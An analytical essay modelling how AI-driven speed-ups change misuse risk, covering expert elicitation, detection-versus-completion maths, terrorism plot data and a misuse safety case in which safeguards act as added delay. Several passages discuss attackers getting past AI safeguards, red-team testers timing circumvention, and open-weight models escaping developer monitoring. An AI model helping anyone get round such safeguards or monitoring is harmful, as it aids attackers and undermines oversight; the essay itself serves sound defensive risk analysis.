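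To estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and each level of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as they considered more capable AI.

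Experts may disagree less about success rates than attempt rates because, as Murray and colleagues point out, probabilities can't exceed 1, which leaves less room to disagree. They don't necessarily understand success rates better. If one step of an attack already works 60% of the time, AI can multiply that by 1.67 at most, whereas 200 attempts a year could in principle become 400 or 4,000. But if AI mainly saves attackers time, its main effect is among the quantities on which expert judgement varies most, which makes that effect hard to estimate.

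The experts who expected more attempts argued that the technical parts of an attack took the most time and that AI could cut that time drastically. The doubts were mostly about whether groups would want to carry out many more attacks or would worry about attracting attention, which the experts found hard to take into account. Whether a compression factor leads to an equal increase in the attempt rate depends on how groups would behave, and this can't be determined by measuring how fast people work with AI.

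Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates in the role of five security specialists. They used these simulated experts for all nine scenarios because the human study was too slow and expensive to repeat. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely number of attempts per group rose from 200 to about 215 with the best AI of late 2025, and to about 250 with AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used. The most likely number of groups rose from 10 to about 12 and then 18. Multiplying attempts per group by the number of groups gives a volume uplift of roughly 1.3 and then 2.2, mostly from additional groups. These results are only a rough guide because the published uplift figures use averages over wide distributions. The range for attempts per group with the more capable AI runs from 72 to 712.

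In all nine scenarios, some other factor changed risk more than attempts per attacker did. Murray and colleagues compared the factors on a logarithmic scale, so if AI doubled the attempts and quadrupled the chance of success, they would attribute a third of the increase to attempts. The simulated experts attributed their low estimates to the greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. They also expected people to spend time checking the AI's output.

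However, this is weak evidence that speed matters little. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts may therefore be least reliable on the factors that a time saving would change. Some of their results also look like artefacts. In the espionage scenario, for example, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the number of attacks, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

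Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They present the results as illustrations of what such models can do, and think they are better used for comparisons, such as which risks to prioritise. That seems right, particularly for attempt rates, because even the baseline without AI spans a factor of almost seven.

Data on observed misuse doesn't yet show whether AI leads attackers to make more attempts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations was growing. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of its study period to 56% in the second. These figures measure how many actors use AI and how dangerous their activities are, but not how many attempts each actor makes or would have made without AI.

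### Responses by attackers and defenders

A more basic objection is that multiplying separate factors ignores how attackers and defenders respond to each other. If faster attacks are also more profitable, the number of attackers could rise sharply. If losses mount, defenders will spend more on security, and further attacks will bring in less as the easiest targets run out. In the hypothetical case, halving the cycle gives one expected success a year if nobody responds. If the higher returns attracted five more attackers, the figure would be 1.5. If defenders instead halved p, it would be 0.5, the same as without AI.

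On this view, it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage they expect, so that their answers can account for such responses. Agreement on narrow questions may even be misleading, because experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree about how the factors combine, and a model that applies one formula to everybody hides that disagreement.

The reply is that narrow questions are easier to answer and make it clearer what people disagree about. Two experts who give different totals may have imagined different attacks. A model can also let its factors vary together, for example through copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions. But someone then has to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out.

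The objection is strong against long-range forecasts. Murray and colleagues say that attackers, defenders and police constantly adapt, so models of cybercrime need regular updating. They left improvements in defence out of these first versions because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI sooner. If so, the simple product may be a fair guide to the period before defenders catch up, but it becomes less reliable the longer defenders have had to respond. Asking experts to estimate both the factors and the total would help to show how much the product differs from the total.

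## Less time in which to be detected and stopped

An attacker risks discovery throughout preparation, so preparing faster can raise the chance of reaching the attack. Even if new attackers appear at a constant rate and each tries only once, a speed-up can permanently raise the rate of completed attempts when someone is trying to stop them, whereas it causes only a temporary surge when nobody intervenes.

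### The race between completion and detection

Completion and interdiction (stopping an attempt before the attacker carries it out) are competing risks. Let δ (delta) be the detection hazard, the hazard rate at which someone discovers and stops an attempt in progress. If δ is constant, the chance of getting through t years undetected is exp(−δt), for the same reason that a constant hazard of completion gives S(t) = exp(−λt). An attempt that takes exactly T years escapes with probability exp(−δT). If T varies, the escape probability is the average of this over all attempts:

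escape probability = E[exp(−δT)]

Suppose δ is 1 per year in the hypothetical case. An attempt that takes exactly 12 months escapes with probability exp(−1), or 37%. If AI cuts the time to six months, the probability rises to exp(−0.5), or 61%.

If the times to completion and detection are exponentially distributed, with hazards λ and δ, an attempt is completed before it is detected with probability λ/(λ + δ). With δ at 1 per year, that is 50% for a mean completion time of 12 months and 67% for a mean of six. An attempt with two exponential stages must finish each stage before being detected. With a mean of six months per stage, each stage has a completion hazard of 2 per year, and the probability of escaping detection is (2/3)², or 44%. With three months per stage, it is (4/5)², or 64%.

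| Distribution of T | δ = 1, mean 12 months | δ = 1, mean 6 months | δ = 3, mean 12 months | δ = 3, mean 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Two-stage Erlang | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

More attempts escape detection when durations vary, because some are quick and nearly always finish before they can be stopped. The speed-up from AI also makes less difference, because those quick attempts would nearly always escape without it.

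At δ = 3 with a fixed duration, halving the time raises the escape probability about 4.5-fold, compared with 1.65-fold at δ = 1, so the relative effect of compression is largest where interdiction is strong. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how durations are distributed. However strong the interdiction, doubling the speed can't multiply the escape probability by more than 2 if durations are exponentially distributed, or by more than 4 if there are two equal stages. Only a fixed duration has no such limit, so claiming an increase as large as 4.5-fold requires evidence that preparation times vary little.

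The absolute increase in escape probability is largest at a moderate detection hazard. With a fixed duration, it peaks at δ of about 1.4, where halving the time raises the escape probability from 25% to 50%. The increase is 17 percentage points at δ = 3 and about five at δ = 0.1, where nine in ten attempts would have escaped anyway.

If ten attackers start each year and make one attempt each, then with δ = 1 and a fixed duration, AI raises the number of completed attempts from 3.7 to 6.1 a year and the expected number of successes from 0.18 to 0.30. The probability p that a completed attempt succeeds stays at 5%. A trial that estimates p under laboratory conditions, where nobody is looking for the participants, can't measure this effect.

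The effect on escape probability also depends on when the risk of detection falls. Suppose, as before, that AI cuts nine months of the work to three and can't shorten the remaining three months. If the detection hazard is 1 per year throughout, the escape probability rises from 37% to 61%. If the same total risk falls entirely within the original nine months, it rises to 72%. If the risk falls entirely within the remaining three months, the escape probability stays at 37%.

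### Detection per month or per action

The formula exp(−δT) treats detection as something that could happen on any day, as when an informant might decide to talk. Many attempts come to notice because the attackers do something visible, such as making a purchase, approaching a recruit or sending a message. If an attempt needs n such actions and each one leads to interdiction with probability q, independently of the others, then

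escape probability = (1 − q)ⁿ

Time doesn't appear in this formula. With 20 actions and a 5% risk of detection from each, 36% of attempts escape whether they take 12 months or six. An attacker who takes the same actions in half the time faces twice the detection hazard for half as long, so the total risk is unchanged. Anyone who shortens T in a risk model without changing δ is therefore assuming that detection depends on time.

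Real attempts probably face both kinds of risk. Suppose δ is 0.5 per year and the attempt also needs ten actions, each with a 5% risk. Halving the time then raises the escape probability from 36% to 47%. This gain is less than half of what it would be if all the risk depended on time.

Speed can help attackers even when all the risk comes from their actions, because defenders need time to respond. Suppose the 20 actions are evenly spaced and police need three months to make an arrest after noticing one. In a 12-month attempt, the last five actions come too late to lead to an arrest in time, and police fail to stop 46% of attempts. In a six-month attempt, the last ten come too late, and police fail to stop 60%. Faster police work could remove this advantage.

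Working faster may also make attackers easier to detect. *Resource Allocation for Domestic Counterterrorism* describes a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency in terrorist and criminal networks. If halving the time also raised the detection rate δ from 1 to 1.5 per year, the escape probability would be 47% instead of 61%. If it doubled δ, the escape probability would be the same as without the speed-up.

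Using AI can itself leave traces. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that developers can monitor the use of a model they host and withdraw access to it, but can't do either once people have downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public). Attackers who save time by using a hosted model could therefore face an extra risk of detection that they would avoid with an open-weight model. If AI halves the length of a 12-month attempt at δ = 1, monitoring would have to stop 39% of the attempts that would otherwise escape detection to cancel the attackers' gain.

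AI may also leave fewer traces by making some visible actions unnecessary. If the 20 actions fell to 15, the escape probability would rise from 36% to 46% even if the attack took just as long. An analyst should enter this effect as a lower n, not a higher compression factor.

The American Terrorism Study, a database drawn mainly from federal court records, offers some evidence on whether the time a plan takes or the number of preparatory acts matters more to whether it fails. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021) used it in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* to compare failed and successful terrorist incidents in the United States from 1980 to October 2016. The failure rate was 24% for plans that took 20 days or less, 51% for 21 to 95 days, 52% for 96 to 285 days and 53% for anything longer. It was 32% for plans with up to two known preparatory acts, 42% for three to five and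 72% for six or more.

A constant daily risk of detection can't produce the first of these patterns. If that risk caused 52% of 190-day plans to fail, it would cause 4% of ten-day plans and 79% of 400-day plans to fail. Technical failures could explain why even very short plans often failed, but not why the failure rate stopped rising after three weeks.

The steadier increase in failure with the number of acts looks more like the result of each action carrying a risk of detection. However, investigators who have infiltrated a plot can tell a court far more about what the plotters did, so failed plots may have more known acts partly because they failed.

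Differences between groups cast doubt on both explanations. Far-left groups planned the longest and had many known acts, yet only 24% of their incidents failed. About 80% of plots by Islamic State affiliates took 95 days or less, but 75% failed, the same share as al-Qaeda and its affiliated movements, whose plots generally took longer. How closely investigators were watching each group may have mattered more than speed. Smith and colleagues examined one factor at a time, so they couldn't separate these influences.

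The data also don't show that needing fewer accomplices makes an attacker safer. Smith and colleagues found that 35% of incidents with four or more participants failed, compared with 49% of those with one, although they had expected larger groups to fail more often. They suggest this is because larger groups spread their preparations over more people. The far-left and environmental groups, which seldom failed and usually worked in teams, probably account for part of the difference.

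### Measuring plots that end in arrest

Kaplan's data on 35 jihadi plots, which lasted 270 days on average, can be used in a competing-risks calculation. Twenty-eight of the plots ended in arrest and seven in an attempted or completed attack. Kaplan found 26 of the plots among 1,054 federal terrorism prosecutions, most of which involved no specific plan to attack the United States, and added nine from other sources.

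For each plot, Kaplan looked in court documents and press reports for an early date, before which the plot had not begun, and a late date, by which it certainly had. He didn't try to find the exact start day, which the plotters themselves may not have known. In one case the two dates were 1 December 2004 and 19 May 2005. The plot ended on 31 August 2005, so it had lasted between 104 and 273 days.

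He then treated every start date between the two limits as equally likely and chose the duration curve that made the observations as a whole most probable. The relevant range for the plot above is 104 to 273 days, and his fitted curve puts 42% of plots in that range.

The data left out plots still in progress at the end of June 2011, so long plots were more likely to be missing. To correct for this, Kaplan divided each plot's probability by the chance that a plot with those possible start dates would end within the study period. An exponential curve fitted the data clearly worse than a two-phase curve.

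Five plots lacked usable start dates. Kaplan's slides on the research include one in which a security guard killed the attacker and another in which the arrest took place in Beirut. American courts are a poor source of information on plotters who die or whose cases are handled by another country.

The 270 days aren't an estimate of T, because arrests cut most of the plots short. Each arrest censors T, meaning we know only that the attack hadn't happened by then. Standard methods can correct for this if the timing of arrests is unrelated to how close the plotters were to attacking.

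That condition is doubtful here. As Smith and colleagues note, investigators who know about a plot must decide whether to step in at once or let it continue while they collect evidence. If they plan to make the arrest shortly before the attack, a faster plot will lead to an earlier arrest. Speed then helps only plotters whom investigators have not found, or who move faster than investigators expect.

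Counting stings as interdictions can also make detection look more effective against capable attackers than it is. In a sting, investigators partly determine how long the plot lasts, and the plotter might never have managed a real attack alone. A blog post from IIASA, an international research institute, describes a 2012 case in which undercover agents spent months with a man who wanted to attack the New York Federal Reserve Bank, and supplied him with a fake bomb.

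The data also leave out plots that nobody detected and that never led to an attack. The dataset ends in 2011, and policing and the kinds of plots have changed since then.

### What faster plots could do to these numbers

The following calculation is an illustration that uses Kaplan's counts, and its results are not his findings. Suppose both hazards are constant. A mean duration of 270 days implies a combined hazard of 1.35 per year. Since four plots ended in arrest for every one that reached an attack, the detection hazard is 1.08 and the attack hazard 0.27. Plots begin at the observed rate of 35 in 9.8 years, or 3.57 a year. Now let AI double the attack hazard:

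| | Baseline | Attack hazard doubled | Both hazards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plots reaching an attack | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Attacks per year | 0.71 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Arrests per year | 2.86 | 2.38 | 2.86 |
| Plots in progress | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Attacks rise by two-thirds even though the number of people plotting does not. Arrests and the number of plots in progress each fall by a sixth, so an agency that judged the threat by its caseload would think things were improving. To keep the share of plots that reach an attack at 20%, the agency would have to double the detection hazard as well.

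These attacks include failed ones, so the number that cause the intended harm still depends on p. With seven attacks among 35 plots, the 95% confidence interval for the starting share runs from about 10% to 36%. Doubling the attack hazard would raise these bounds to 18% and 53%.

A constant attack hazard of 0.27 per year also implies, implausibly, that plots would take 3.7 years on average if nobody intervened. If plots instead have two equal stages, and a constant detection hazard lets 20% through, doubling the speed of both stages raises the share that get through to 38%. If all plots take the same fixed time, halving that time raises the share from 20% to 45%. The 33% in the table is at the low end if detection depends on time, and too high if it depends on actions.

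Kaplan's work on staffing relies on a weaker assumption. *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2013) describes formulas that apply when the chance of detecting a plot at any moment is proportional to the chance of an attack at that moment, even if both change as the plot develops. If the detection hazard is always k times the attack hazard, agents detect a share k/(1 + k) of plots, whatever the distribution of durations. Kaplan's numbers correspond to k = 4, which means agents detect 80% of plots.

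This matches his staffing result, reported in the IIASA post, that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80% to 89%. Doubling k to 8 gives a detection rate of 8/9, and doubling it again gives only 94%. If AI doubled the attack hazard and left the detection hazard unchanged, k would fall to 2 and the detection rate to 67%. Returning to 80% would take twice as many agents. For comparison, Kaplan's slides report that the FBI increased its special agents working on terrorism from 1,351 to 2,398, or 77%, after the attacks of September 2001.

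With proportional hazards, speed can also have no effect on the detection rate. If detection keeps pace with the plot because each step forward exposes the plotters, k stays at 4 and the detection rate stays at 80%. An analyst has to decide whether AI changes k, and can't determine that from data on past plots.

Attackers and governments may also adjust to each other. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) analyses terrorists who choose how often to attack, expecting the state to make its best response. AI could then change the number of plots as well as their speed. Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) extend the underlying model to staffing decisions over time. They find that the best number of counterterrorism agents isn't simply proportional to the number of undetected plots, and that agents become relatively ineffective when terrorists can mount attacks very efficiently.

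### Agents who are busy with other plots

So far, the detection hazard has been the same however many plots there are. In *Terror Queues*, Kaplan makes the hazard for each undetected plot proportional to the number of free agents. An agent who has infiltrated one plot isn't free to look for others until the arrest.

In his main example, there are 30 agents, and 100 plots begin each year, each taking a year on average. Each free agent adds 0.1 per year to a plot's detection hazard, and a detected plot occupies its agent for three months on average. In the long run, about 15 agents are busy and 15 are free, so each plot faces a detection hazard of 1.5 per year. Agents stop 60 plots a year, and the other 40 lead to attacks.

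Solving Kaplan's equations for faster or more numerous plots gives these long-run averages:

| Plots started per year | Mean time to attack | Busy agents (of 30) | Plots stopped per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 months | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 6 months | 12 | 48 | 52 |
| 200 | 12 months | 22 | 88 | 112 |
| 200 | 6 months | 18 | 74 | 126 |

Doubling the number of plots almost triples the number of attacks, from 40 to 112. If agents still detected the same share of plots, there would be 80 attacks. The other 32 occur because agents are too busy to detect as large a share. Most risk models multiply independent factors, so they would leave out these 32 attacks.

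Doubling only the speed has a smaller effect. Agents find fewer plots before the attack, so more agents are free to search and each undetected plot faces a somewhat higher hazard of detection. If the number of free agents had stayed at 15, there would be 57 attacks instead of 52. If AI leads attackers to start more plots as well as finish them sooner, the extra plots account for most of the increase in attacks in this example.

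These figures probably understate the effect of speed, because Kaplan assumes that agents always stop a detected plot in time. Suppose a detected plot could still go ahead during the three months that an arrest takes on average. With constant hazards, one in five detected plots would reach the attack before an arrest. If plots moved twice as fast, one in three would.

False leads weaken detection further. Kaplan's slides cite an audit which found that the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorism threats between July 2004 and November 2007, the overwhelming majority of which had no connection to terrorism. In an example based on suicide bombings in Israel, he assumes that there are 50 teams of agents and informants and that only a tenth of the cases they close are real. At any time, about 37 teams are busy with false leads and four with real plots, which leaves nine to search for new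 plots. More agents in the field may not help if nobody can process what they report. Feinstein and Kaplan show that harmful queues form when an intelligence agency collects more information than it can analyse.

Real data on undercover work are classified, so Kaplan's examples are hypothetical, and he chose the simplest available form for the detection rate. But the general mechanism seems robust, because any agency with limited staff can follow only so many plots at once.

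The slides list four ways to reduce successful attacks: delay terrorists, improve detection, speed up interdiction and have more agents. In the main example, doubling the time an attack takes would cut attacks from 40 to 29 a year. AI assistance that shortens preparation would undo some of the benefit of delaying measures.

### How long planning takes

The probability of escape depends on the whole distribution of preparation times, and data from Smith and colleagues suggest that this distribution is very wide. They could date both the incident and at least one preparatory act in 272 cases. The median planning time was 108 days, the mean was 310 days, and the longest was more than six and a half years. Half of the environmental incidents took 20 days or less to plan, while more than half of the far-left incidents took at least 286 days.

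Plot lengths vary so much that their average is a poor guide to the effect of AI. As a rough approximation, suppose a quarter of plots take 10 days, a quarter 55, a quarter 180 and a quarter 1,000, which gives a mean of 311 days. With δ = 1 per year, doubling everyone's speed raises the escape probability from 63% to 74%. If every plot took 311 days, it would rise from 43% to 65%. The slowest quarter of plots, which may also be the most ambitious, accounts for about 43% of the gain in the mixed case, more than any other quarter.

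Smith and colleagues measured planning time up to the actual or intended date of the incident, so an arrest doesn't automatically shorten the measured time the way it does in Kaplan's data. However, they start counting at the first recorded preparatory act, and plotters may have begun well before that. Visible activity also tends to come late, with 56% of all dated acts falling within three months of the incident and 36% within 30 days. If detection follows visible acts, much of the risk of detection may fall in a short final period, and AI that mainly shortens early study would do little to reduce that risk.

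Newer risk work still relies on this dataset. Zhang's taxonomy, which describes potential attackers by attributes such as skill, money and time horizon, uses it to set the time categories for physical attacks. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spend in a network before detection, which measures a different phase. Zhang gives the interquartile range of planning times as 20 to about 95 days, but the quartiles that Smith and colleagues report put it at roughly 20 to 285 days. Zhang also states that one in five plots took ten days or less, but the corresponding figure in the original is the share of preparatory acts that took place in the last ten days. A risk model that used Zhang's numbers would make typical plots look much shorter than they were, and so understate how much time AI could save.

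Zhang adds categories for attempts that take less than a day or less than a week, because AI may shorten timelines. The support for this is an assessment in which experts judged that a model increased the speed and breadth of biological research, so it isn't evidence about how long whole plots take. For physical attacks, an analyst still has to start from planning times recorded before 2017 and apply a compression factor measured on another kind of work.

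## Attackers who give up after a limited time

Some attackers lose patience and give up before they are ready, without anyone stopping them. If AI makes an attack quicker to prepare, more of them will finish preparing before they give up. Saving time therefore raises the chance of success, even if nobody tries more often.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a risk model around this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen threshold. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer that relies on safeguards to prevent its AI assistant from helping with a large-scale attack. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, presents the model as the link between tests of those safeguards and decisions about releasing the assistant.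 The model covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

### Time-cost curves and patience

The model needs two curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), is the chance that a novice succeeds after investing time t. The other curve describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call this willingness T, but T already stands for preparation time here, so W (for patience) is used below, with density f_W(t). Then

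annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_W(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts that novices start each year and D is the expected damage from a success. The integral is just an average over novices with different amounts of patience. If half of them stop after a month, with a 1% chance of success by then, and half stop after a year, with a 9% chance, the average is 5%.

Before this model, *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga, 2015) added time to diagrams of attack steps and defences because an attacker with more time is more likely to succeed.

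An attacker finishes only if T is no longer than W. The time-cost curve merges two things that earlier sections kept apart, namely the chance of being ready by time t and the chance p that a completed attempt works. If p doesn't depend on how long preparation took,

p(t) = p × (1 − S(t))

where S(t) is still the chance that the attacker is preparing at time t. AI that runs the clock c times as fast changes the curve to p(ct) and leaves p alone. A trial that gave people three months and counted the successes would therefore report a higher success rate with AI, even if AI had done nothing except save time.

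In this model, an attempt is any case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying. So a includes attempts that novices abandon, whereas the attempt rate in earlier sections includes only completed ones.

Clymer and colleagues calculate the uplift by subtracting the risk without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant. Their printed formula for the risk without the assistant contains the time-cost curve for the assistant without safeguards. This is apparently a misprint, since their list of inputs includes a separate curve for the case without AI. Taken literally, the formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with the same assistant without safeguards. Safeguards can only add time in this model, so the uplift could never be above zero.

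### How a faster attack becomes a likelier one

Suppose completion times are exponential with a mean of 24 months, and the time before an attacker gives up is exponential with a mean of three months. The attacker has to finish before giving up, just as they had to finish before being arrested in the previous section, so the chance of finishing is 3/(3 + 24), or 11%. If AI halves the mean completion time to 12 months, the chance rises to 3/(3 + 12), or 20%. With ten novices starting each year and p at 5%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.056 to 0.1 a year.

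The size of the increase depends on how patient the attackers are:

| Mean patience | Chance of finishing, mean completion 24 months | Chance of finishing, mean completion 12 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 11% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 33% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 50% | 67% | 1.3 |
| 120 months | 83% | 91% | 1.1 |

Most attackers who would keep going for ten years would finish without AI, so it only makes them finish sooner. AI almost doubles the chance of finishing for those who lose interest after a few weeks, though that chance is low to begin with.

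An average of three months can come from a mix of both kinds of people. Suppose nine in ten novices stop after one month and the rest would carry on for 21 months. Mean patience is still three months, and with exponential completion times the speed-up raises the share who finish from 9.5% to 15.5%. The impatient majority accounts for about 60% of that increase, though only about 40% of those who finish without AI. Estimates of uplift are therefore quite sensitive to how many people would make a brief, half-hearted attempt, which is hard to find out.

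The distribution of completion times can matter even more. If the work has two equal exponential stages and patience is exponential with a mean of three months, halving the mean completion time from 24 months to 12 raises the chance of finishing from 4% to 11%. If the work always takes exactly the mean time, the same halving raises the chance from 0.03% to 1.8%, a 55-fold increase. Relying on a figure like that seems rash, because the baseline depends entirely on how many people would keep going for two years, and nobody has good data on this.

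It is also unclear whether novices tire of waiting as quickly as they tire of working. In the hypothetical case, the attack takes 12 months, including three months of waiting that AI can't shorten, and AI cuts the total to six months. If patience is exponentially distributed with a mean of three months and waiting tires novices as much as working does, the share who last rises from 1.8% to 14%. If waiting doesn't tire them, only the work counts, which falls from nine months to three, and the share rises from 5% to 37%. The increase is 7.4-fold in both cases, but AI adds many more attacks in the second.

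### Safeguards as added time

In the model, safeguards add a delay. A novice who would reach a given chance of success after time t with an unrestricted assistant instead reaches it at t + e, where e is the time the safeguards add. This shifts the whole time-cost curve to the right, so more people give up before they succeed. Security engineers have long thought this way. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), earlier researchers borrowed the idea from burglary ratings for safes, which state how long a safe should withstand a break-in.

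The developer estimates the delay by paying testers to try to get past the safeguards and recording how long they spend. A separate test measures how much time attackers would lose to account bans, and the developer adds this to the total.

In the example with exponential times and a mean patience of three months, the unrestricted assistant raises the share of attackers who finish from 11% to 20%. If safeguards made each step take 50% longer, the mean completion time would be 18 months instead of 12, and 14% would finish. The safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the uplift.

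A single delay of three months at the start would have a bigger effect. Only 37% of these novices would outlast it, so the share who finish would drop from 20% to 7%, which is lower than the share without any AI. Some novices might waste three months on an assistant that won't help them, but others would notice and go back to working without it, so a cautious analyst shouldn't let the estimate fall below 11%.

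Delay is much less effective against patient attackers. If their mean patience is 24 months, the unrestricted assistant raises the share who finish from 50% to 67%, and the same three-month delay lowers it only to 59%. A safeguard that cancels the uplift for impatient novices would leave patient attackers with about half of it.

### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. This is harder than it sounds, especially for the assumption that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.

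AI might well change that number, by attracting new attackers or letting existing ones start again sooner. Suppose ten novices start each year without AI and 20 with it. If the shares who finish are 11% and 20%, and p is 5%, AI adds 0.144 expected successes a year. The model gives 0.044 if the analyst enters ten attempts. Entering 20, which seems cautious, still gives only 0.089, because the model also applies 20 to the case without AI and so inflates the baseline. The simplest fix is to use a different number of attempts for each case, as Murray and colleagues do.

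Another assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. This leaves out better-executed attacks that do more damage, and any effect AI has on patience. A novice who can see progress may keep going for longer. If mean patience rose from three months to four, the share of attackers who finish with AI would rise from 20% to 25%. Most of these omissions make the estimate too low.

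Attackers' patience could also depend on the defences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and attackers who then decide how much effort to invest. Faster repair shortens each compromise and also makes compromises less likely, because attackers have less reason to invest. In one experiment, a defender who could invest in faster repair as well as better discovery cut the expected compromise time from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and total costs from 6.57 to 4.10. A model with fixed patience would miss this deterrent effect and overstate the risk from a developer known to respond quickly.

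The model also assumes that novices can't succeed in under two weeks. That may be reasonable for a difficult attack today, but it becomes less accurate as AI improves. If AI made a six-week attack four times as fast, it would take about 11 days, and the model would leave out novices who succeed that quickly. This again makes the estimate too low, most of all for the most capable systems.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters less than one might expect, because the model calculates only expected damage. The assumption fails if one person's discovery helps everyone else, since the delay from safeguards would then fall for all attackers at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately.

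The remaining two assumptions concern how people use the assistant. One is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers could adapt and lose less time than the model predicts, which would make the estimate too low. The testers may work through requests in any order, so their results should partly correct for this.

The other is that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't benefit from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for this number to keep the estimate conservative. That works in their test of how quickly the developer fixes flaws, where a higher number lets testers get more out of each flaw before it is fixed. In the risk formula, though, a higher number lowers the estimated risk, because safeguards delay an attacker more often when the same progress takes more requests.

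Some features of the method push the estimate upwards. The testers should be more skilled than novices, so they will probably need less time to get past the safeguards. The safeguards also include reports to the police, but the model counts a ban only as lost time and leaves out the possibility of arrest. It is a matter of judgement whether these features outweigh the errors in the other direction, and the safety case's evidence for its assumptions is expert assessment.

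Patience is probably the hardest input to estimate. The time horizon in Zhang's taxonomy is a similar quantity, but for physical attacks it is based on terrorists' planning times, which Zhang treats only as a proxy. Planning times can understate patience, because someone who attacked after 100 days might have been willing to spend 1,000. But people who lost interest after a month rarely appear in court records, so the data overrepresent persistent attackers, which biases estimates of patience upward. There is no obvious way to tell which error is larger.

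How long safeguards delay attackers is also uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers build and release models so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work. Murray and colleagues write that a quantified safety case needs very high confidence in each part, and that simple ways of combining the parts often rely on the questionable assumption that they are independent. If a case rested on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%.

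Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with very uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, which seems right if people use it to compare cases and don't treat its output as a measurement. They also warn against combining many cautious assumptions, because a model that keeps producing false alarms would burden developers for no benefit.

### When safeguards suddenly fail

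Safeguards that hold up at release may fail later, once many more people have looked for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and, if risk is heading for the threshold, repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month. They chose one month arbitrarily, as a stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

They simulated the worst case to check whether a developer who responds within a month acts soon enough. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment the safeguards stop working altogether. With example parameters, annualised risk climbs quickly and then levels off at a higher value. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who acts within one month has two months to spare.

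The delay arises because attacks take time. On the day of the failure, most novices are still far from ready, and the simulation lets them continue from the point they have reached, but faster. It also assumes that the assistant becomes as helpful as one with no safeguards, which is suitably pessimistic. It is optimistic in assuming that the failure doesn't change how many people try or when they start. News of the failure could attract new attackers within days, and risk would then rise sooner.

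The printed pseudo-code gives further reasons to doubt the three months. It appears to add the progress a novice made before the failure to a total that already includes it, which would make risk rise too fast. It also records a success on the day the novice's patience runs out, rather than the day the attack is ready. A novice who is ready after one month but was willing to spend six would count as attacking in month six. Recording successes late does not change long-run annual risk, but it can delay the apparent rise after a failure. It also means that a speed-up would not bring any individual attack forward.

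Suppose instead that attackers act as soon as they are ready, and that risk takes three months to cross the threshold. If better AI doubled the speed of all work after the failure, risk would cross the threshold within a month and a half. At three times the speed, it would cross within a month, leaving the developer no margin. At ten times the speed, the developer would have nine days at most. The actual times would be somewhat shorter, because fewer attackers would have given up.

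The developer must also notice the failure. If that took two months and the repair took another month, there would be no margin even at the original speed. Restricting access also doesn't undo the help attackers have already received. If the assistant is most useful early in an attempt, a month of unrestricted access might be enough, and some of the resulting attacks would come after the developer had responded.

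A case from June 2026 gives some idea of how fast a real response can be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, an automated filter for harmful requests, that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms that access to Fable 5 has returned. The suspension and repair took 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July.

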